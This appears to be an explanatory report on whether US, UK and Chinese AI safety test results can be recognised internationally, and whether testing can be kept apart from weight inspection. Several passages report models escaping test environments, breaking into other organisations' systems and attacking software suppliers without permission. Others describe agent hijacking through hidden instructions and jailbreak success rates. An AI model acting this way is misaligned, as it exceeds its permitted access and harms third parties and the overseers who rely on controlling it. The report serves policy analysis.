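# Can one country's AI safety tests count internationally, and can testing be kept apart from inspection of model weights?

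## The two questions in dispute and who is asking them

Several governments now test advanced AI models, including foreign ones, for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and has tested American systems as well as Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. No treaty settles what standing a test result has outside the country that produced it, or how much of a foreign company's model a tester may examine.

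By late 2026 both gaps had become an issue between the United States and China. The two governments had opened a dialogue on AI risks, and American officials expected it to include an exchange of testing methods. Chinese state media and scholars objected that American companies and agencies were deciding for everyone what a safe model is. The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is recognition, or whether a test result from one country counts in another as evidence that a model meets a shared standard. The second is access, or what a tester may see, and perhaps keep, while producing the result.

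### What a model is made of

The core of a modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. When a user types a sentence, a program turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds of this, the weights encode what the model has learned.

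The training data are the text, images and other material that go into the process. The engineering parameters are the design choices behind it: the architecture (how many layers the model has and how they connect), the training settings (such as the size of each shift), and the computing set-up that lets thousands of chips share the job. A competitor who learned these details would still have to pay for a training run, but could skip many of the failed experiments that came before it.

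The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them, run them on their own machines and train them further. The developer need not publish the training data, the complete code or the training process, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua points out in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users only send requests and receive answers.

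Weights are worth protecting because they are the finished product and can be copied like any other file. Anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can train away the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful requests. The developer cannot recall a leaked copy. Ding and Anderson explain in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that open-weight systems appeal to hackers who want to run them locally and change their settings, and cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

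China's practice has shifted accordingly. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released its latest flagship without the weights, and in October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report that the same draft could limit overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) recounts that American authorities have taken up industry complaints that Chinese developers stole US models. Each government therefore has something to lose if an inspection reveals too much about its country's models.

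### What a test can establish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They may test how good the model is at hacking or biology, or whether it lies or takes on tasks nobody assigned. Much of this testing needs only black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and sees only the outputs. White-box access lets the tester read or change the model's weights and internal activity.

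Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking exercises. Whether that result is acceptable depends on a standard, which is a written requirement that someone can check, and on a conformity assessment, which is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirement. NPR describes outside evaluators working without a uniform set of rules, and quotes Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research on how hard it is to learn much from a result beyond the specific settings of the test.

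The right list of tests also depends on how the developer releases the model. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practice, designed largely for closed models, misses risks peculiar to open-weight ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family satisfied all four of the approaches they propose, and most satisfied none. A national test result can show international compliance only if countries share a requirement, and the United States and China have none for dangerous capabilities.

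### Settling one question without the other

Open-weight models show most clearly that recognition and access are different. Once a Chinese developer publishes its weights, any foreign laboratory can download and examine them without negotiating access. CAISI could run every test it has on such a model, and the Chinese government could still reject the finding because it disputed the choice of tests, the threshold or the tester's competence.

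Two governments could also recognise each other's test results without anyone inspecting model weights. They could agree on a set of test questions, a procedure for asking them and a passing score, and then accept each other's certificates for closed models that the testers had reached only through the developer's ordinary service. The certificates would rest on weaker evidence than a full inspection could supply, and either government might later regret that.

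Existing American practice covers the US government's access to American firms' models, but not whether Beijing, Brussels or anyone else must recognise its conclusions. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets the government obtain certain models up to 30 days before release, and the framework that the White House showed to companies on 4 August specified that the review would take the form of testing, Xinhua reported.

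In practice the two questions affect each other. A government that doubts a foreign result will want to repeat the test, and if it suspects that the developer tuned the model to pass, it may ask to see more than outputs. If the developer refuses, the government can then reject the result for that reason.

### The objections from Beijing

The most detailed Chinese statement came on 30 August 2026 from Yuyuantantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account often signals official thinking on policy, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Spanish by Perfil as *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*. Most of the post, *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026), attacks the company's handling of user data. The last part discusses the coming talks and the question of who should define the safety boundary of frontier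 models.

Yuyuantantian answers that the participating countries should together draw a line between real security threats and mere technological competition. It argues that if one American company has the power to define danger, its competitors will always be judged unsafe. Under its proposal, countries can jointly test and restrict capabilities that could cause severe harm, but ordinary research and commercial use should be free of secret interference. It also wants Washington to investigate its own companies and have them accept third-party audits before asking China to limit releases or disclose risks. The account faults the United States for checking its own firms too lightly, complaining that pre-release access in the June order had shrunk from 90 days in an early version to 30 and that participation was voluntary.

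On 19 September the account went further, in a post that described a company's safety standards becoming American standards, which Washington then pushes on the world. Yicai's *3年13次修改用户隐私协议 Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026) summarizes the post. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* reports that on 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by warning that fearmongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance.

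Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, had made a calmer version of the case in mid-August that also gives Washington's view. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that whoever classifies a model as potentially catastrophic relies mostly on standards that US institutions wrote for US firms' products, and that access to the most capable models then follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. In Dong's account, Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside verification, however sincere, and each position hardens the other. Dong offers no data for the claim about camps, which is the weakest step in the essay because a developer may withhold a powerful hacking tool from a rival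 state for both security and commercial reasons. Dong partly concedes this, saying that when the same words describe a real risk and justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell the purposes apart.

The suspicion has some basis. In July 2025, Reuters' *US tests Chinese AI models for ideological bias favoring Beijing, memo reveals* described how the State and Commerce Departments were working together to ask Chinese models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, and to score how closely the answers matched Beijing's talking points. According to the memo, the answers did lean toward those talking points. But political slant is a different kind of hazard from a cyberattack, and one official said the government might publish the scores to raise alarm about Chinese products.

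In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善*, Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, asks China and the United States to keep technical and safety standards from becoming weapons of rival blocs. Li also favours talks and thinks each country could learn from the other's practice.

None of these Chinese texts explicitly states that one country's test result does not establish international compliance, or that a safety test must not become an audit of weights. Yuyuantantian's post of 30 August never mentions weights, and the audits it calls for are of American firms. Dong comes closest on access, in a call to scientists of all countries for independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets. The position attributed to Beijing on the two questions is therefore inferred from several statements, and quoting it as declared policy would be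 misleading.

### The case from Washington

American officials present testing as a matter of national security. According to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the effort accelerated after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and again after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The voluntary programme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. As of August, it excluded open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the framework should encourage industry and government to share information, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

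None of this gives American test results formal standing abroad, and the administration has shown no interest in an international standard that could do so. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The August exemption fits poorly with the idea that the programme exists to hold back Chinese competitors.

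An American finding could still take effect in other countries without any agreement to recognise it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has urged the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and the US government to coordinate a response with its allies. Huxiu published a Chinese translation in September, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). According to its preface, such threats ultimately serve to lobby for the suppression of China. If allies acted on such assessments, a US result would act as a trade barrier whether or not Beijing had accepted it. This is close to what Yuyuantantian means by American boundaries becoming the world's default rules.

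Washington also has reason to doubt unverified promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine models had one at or before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that the companies may have run tests in private and that the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, a foreign government that wanted to rely on Chinese safety testing would find no published results for most of these models.

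### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stall partly on the make-up of the delegations. When President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the dialogue. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

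The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent led the US side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, the commerce ministry said in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi then met Trump in Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September both sides announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another dialogue in November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

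Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October, set out Chinese hopes for the November round: a shared way of classifying and grading risks, firm rules for reporting incidents, and a forum in which more countries have a say. It argued that later coordination would be impossible without a common definition of "major risk".

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would mean sharing testing methods. He did not propose that either country accept the other's test results or open its models to the other's testers.

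Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

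The two sides then set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether the session took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

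## What American, British and Chinese government tests measure

The "best practices" that Bessent hoped to exchange with China in November differ a good deal between countries. American and British testers mostly measure how much a model could help an attacker, above all with hacking, while Chinese reviewers concentrate on what a model writes to the public. The American and Chinese programmes have also scored political content, each according to its own government's concerns.

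### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. President Trump's AI Action Plan had already directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them on 12 August.

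The testers published their results before the weights were due to be released, so they presumably tested a copy hosted by someone else. They say only that the "hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of hacking tests. They did not report on biology, the model's resistance to hijacking or its politics.

For comparison, the testers used the strongest closed American models and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as the separate programs that screen users' requests, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on.

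One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to write the most powerful exploit it can (a program that uses the flaw in an attack). Models earn credit for each milestone they reach. Crashing V8 is an early milestone, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any command on the victim's machine.

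Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, so its score does not mean that it wrote a third of the exploits. The strongest models reached arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done this in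 earlier tests, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The assessment has no comparable finding for the American models because the testers had turned off those models' outer safeguards.

UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary and list several limits. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route for the attack. The testers therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

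### One completion in ten attempts

One success in ten attempts suggests a success rate of 10%, but ten attempts are very few. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that one attempt does not affect the next. The exact 95% interval then runs between two values of *p*. At the lower value, a result of one or more completions would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%.

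At the upper value, a result of one completion or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 45%.

The data are therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. The single success does show that Kimi K3 can complete the attack under the conditions of the test. Before that run, one could have doubted whether any open-weight model could.

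One completion in ten attempts does not establish how reliably Kimi K3 can complete the test. If its true rate is 10%, a second laboratory that made ten attempts would see no completions about 35% of the time, and could honestly report that the model had failed. The evidence that Kimi K3 performs worse than the American models is stronger, though not equally strong for each. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap as large as one completion against seven would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one against six about 6%. The American models also did better on the average step reached and on ExploitBench, and these measures carry more information than the count of completions.

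A low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 10%, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. That chance would be 2.5% at the low end of the interval and more than 99% at the high end. In a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who could then stop the next one, and the simulation leaves this out.

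UK AISI and CAISI did not set a completion rate above which a model counts as unsafe, so a rate of one in ten is neither a pass nor a fail.

### How others used the findings

In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about CAISI's troubles. Khanna (2026) twice cited the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyberattacks, and linked it to a separate incident in which the model had escaped from another tester's environment. He did not mention the artificial conditions of the network test or the finding at the top of the assessment, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. He instead described Chinese models as potentially only three to six months behind in general.

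The Decoder led its report on the ten attempts with Kimi K3 trailing American models by a wide margin, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one success. Both headlines are accurate. TechInformed's opening lines also include the success rate, the deliberate vulnerabilities and the initial access, the details most likely to be left out when others repeat the result.

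American officials were also accusing Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the company had built Kimi K3 partly this way, using Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The Decoder argued that the test results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would be strong in general but weak at hacking. This is possible, but Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put less effort into training it to hack. The tests measured what Kimi K3 can do, so they provide no direct evidence of how Moonshot trained it.

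In a related study, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned that defenders therefore have a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. Each side of the debate about restrictions can cite a gap of several months, either to argue that Chinese models are far behind or to argue that they have nearly caught up.

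Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own British assessment. Until 2026, UK AISI's publications had covered only American systems, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official. By then the institute had tested models for two years in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It has also published work on whether models can copy themselves, break out of a closed test environment, sabotage safety research or persuade people.

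### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai

CAISI's record on Chinese models is longer. Its first large report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST highlighted two security weaknesses. The first concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. The second concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

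Lutnick went further than these findings. In the announcement, CAISI's staff wrote that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, while Lutnick called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests did show that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse and hijack, but they did not compare foreign models in general, and these weaknesses do not show that the models are hostile.

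The next reports were less one-sided. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure it treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI converts each model's ability into points, and 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was similar in ability to GPT-5, an American model that OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

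DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American systems that were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to DeepSeek reporting results on benchmarks where the model did well. CAISI chose its own benchmarks before it saw any scores, and included tests that developers could not have trained on. It also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The Decoder's headline, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, presented the eight-month gap as a growing American lead, but CAISI described eight months as the usual gap between the two countries' best models.

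CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The agency finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the model's release. CAISI downloaded the published weights and ran the model on servers it rented. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

| Benchmark (% score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
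|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser exploits) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, non-public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

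The Chinese and American models score about the same on the science questions, but the gap is wide on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Summarising the table in one number therefore requires deciding how much each row should count. Repeated tests also rarely give exactly the same result. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later.

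The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers tried public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same sort of work without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese models, although CAISI scored only how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it, a great improvement over DeepSeek's results in 2025. CAISI added that users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so these results show the least that a determined user could get from it.

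### Scoring agreement with the Communist Party

Until early 2026, CAISI also measured how often Chinese models repeated the Chinese government's views. In the DeepSeek evaluation, testers asked politically sensitive questions and counted the answers that matched inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, but the rates were modest. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

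CAISI changed the measure for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Each question now came with a longer list of party talking points, and the score was the average share of them that the model agreed with. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%. CAISI reported scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. It warned readers not to compare these scores with those in the DeepSeek report, because the questions had changed.

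The published scores do not support the former official's claim in Just Security that CAISI has found that ideological alignment grows stronger with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. Kimi K2 Thinking did about as badly in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model, and CAISI considered it relatively uncensored in the three other languages.

CAISI's later publications on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such score. Khanna asked Lutnick why, noting that the Action Plan calls for this kind of testing, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna also wrote that one head of CAISI lost the job in April after four days and the next resigned in July after three months. The letter cited reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments, and requested an explanation by 1 September. In an earlier case,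 according to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but Commerce Department leaders held back the results for months. A foreign reader of CAISI's reports therefore sees the evaluations that political appointees were willing to release.

### Objections to the American tests

The angriest reply to CAISI's DeepSeek report was *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models designed to refuse few requests. Hartford calls the report industrial policy presented as science. He argues that CAISI used private benchmarks nobody else can reproduce and checked the models for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also says CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends a user's data to China, and running the downloaded weights on one's own computer, which does not.

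Hartford's essay wrongly complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was one of the four American models in the comparison. The essay's complaint about private benchmarks is fair, but the problem has no easy remedy. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a high score less meaningful. If the tester keeps the questions secret, outsiders have to trust the score. CAISI's work on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 partly addresses this by combining public and private benchmarks and repeating some of the developers' own results.

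The objection about bias is harder to answer, because a test that counts only Chinese government narratives can show that Chinese models repeat more of them but not which models are politically neutral. That is still useful to someone choosing a model for a search engine or a school. The comparison also depends on which American models are included. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) points out that CAISI left out Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and has produced misinformation and hateful language.

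These reports mostly present Chinese companies' views through the results the companies published themselves. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. The Chinese leadership's objections are more general. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Xi Jinping warned in Shanghai on 17 July against stretching the concept of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. He spoke the day after Kimi K3's release and before the joint assessment. His objection would apply much more to a political score such as CAISI's than to the count of steps that Kimi K3 completed in a simulated network.

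### The American framework for closed models

All these reports concern models that anyone can obtain. The strongest closed American models can instead go through a voluntary review of up to 30 days under Trump's June order. During that time the developer and the government test the model together, and other trusted partners receive it only afterwards, according to *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* (Yao, 2026). Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, adds that the order itself did not distinguish closed models from open ones, and that this distinction emerged only from the meeting with companies on 4 August.

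The White House decided not to publish the framework, and the test results will also stay secret. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public will not learn which companies take part, what criteria the testers apply or who the trusted partners are. He accepts that some details could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well on its merits or because its developer had political connections in Washington.

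The secrecy also limits how other countries could use the results. A foreign regulator cannot recognise a test without knowing what it involved. The American government's published reports are mostly critical assessments of Chinese models, while its findings on the strongest American models stay private. UK AISI partly fills the gap by publishing its own evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including unflattering ones. In September 2026, for example, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

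There are practical reasons to leave out open-weight models. Yao notes that a company that keeps its weights controls when to release the model and can delay while the government tests it. Once thousands of people have downloaded and altered a model, the government has no single developer to work with. Yao also sees commercial motives. Nvidia profits when more companies run open models on its chips, and American officials worry that rules for open models would hold back domestic developers without stopping Chinese ones.

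MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the danger does not depend on how a company releases a model. During a test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently exempt the newer model from review. MacCarthy's reasoning holds for a test before release, since a developer has sole control of the weights until it publishes them. The reasoning is weaker on safeguards. MacCarthy answers that users can remove the safeguards of closed models too, but only the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

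MacCarthy also calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other penalty. The government did use export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

### What a Chinese service must show before launch

China's review, by contrast, focuses on generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. A company that wants to offer such a service to the public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The review is based on a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the full procedure in English. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but it works as a requirement in practice because companies must submit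 material such as their test questions when they register, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values". These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the national image, but also the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets. Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

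To test a model, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out these risks and renews it at least monthly. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Human assessors ask the model at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and automated tools do the same with another random sample. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's answers before any filtering.

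Because one pass mark covers all the questions, risks with more questions carry more weight. In a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, the minimum of 100 on commercial offences makes up 5%. A model could fail all of these, answer the rest acceptably and still pass with about 95%. The minimum for "socialist core values" is 400 questions, or 20%, so a model that failed all of those would score at most about 80% and could not pass. Real banks will differ because providers may write more than the minimum, but the quotas show which risks the drafters wanted to emphasise.

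The standard requires two further banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank, which covers plainly harmful requests. It may refuse no more than 5% of those in the second, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, along with topics such as gender and health. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse anything political, and the model has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably.

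Besides testing the model's answers to questions, Chinese assessors sample its training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors also review training records, security audits of the code and the company's plans for handling backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. China's domestic review therefore covers some of the material that a Chinese company would least like a foreign tester to see.

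It is uncertain how strictly these provisions are enforced. CSET's editors doubt that the tougher ones can be enforced in an industry where companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

Little in the standard resembles the tests of Kimi K3. An early technical document mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed that passage and did not restore it in the final version, according to AI Safety in China. A model could meet the Chinese standard and still be very good at hacking. TC260, the committee that administers the standard, also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0. Earlier versions discussed loss of control and misuse for weapons, but as guidance, with no pass mark.

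The American and Chinese political measures both compare a model's answers with a list of ideas that the government regards as harmful. A Chinese service that scores badly may not launch, whereas CAISI's score carried no penalty, applied to foreign products and has since disappeared from its publications. The British institute seems to have no equivalent. It has studied how well chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters, but that research measures effects on users, not whether a model's answers follow a government's line.

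Such measures hinder any shared standard, but only partly, because most of what the two countries test is not political. Both want models to resist manipulation and refuse to help with terrorism. They could recognise each other's results for those risks and leave each government to judge political speech at home.

### CAICT's voluntary assessments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the Chinese tests closest to CAISI's. Companies sign up to have their products assessed. CAICT scheduled the 2026 tests for June and July and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The programme covers coding models, agents and AI smartphones, among other things.

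In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It classed two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". In other tests, it found that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to trick it. In September 2025, CAISI reported much the same weakness in DeepSeek's models. Because Chinese and American government bodies both found this weakness in Chinese models of that period, the American finding is harder to dismiss as propaganda.

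CAICT's work also has a political side. It and the company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. They found sensitive content in 6% of cases and described this as a new kind of content security risk.

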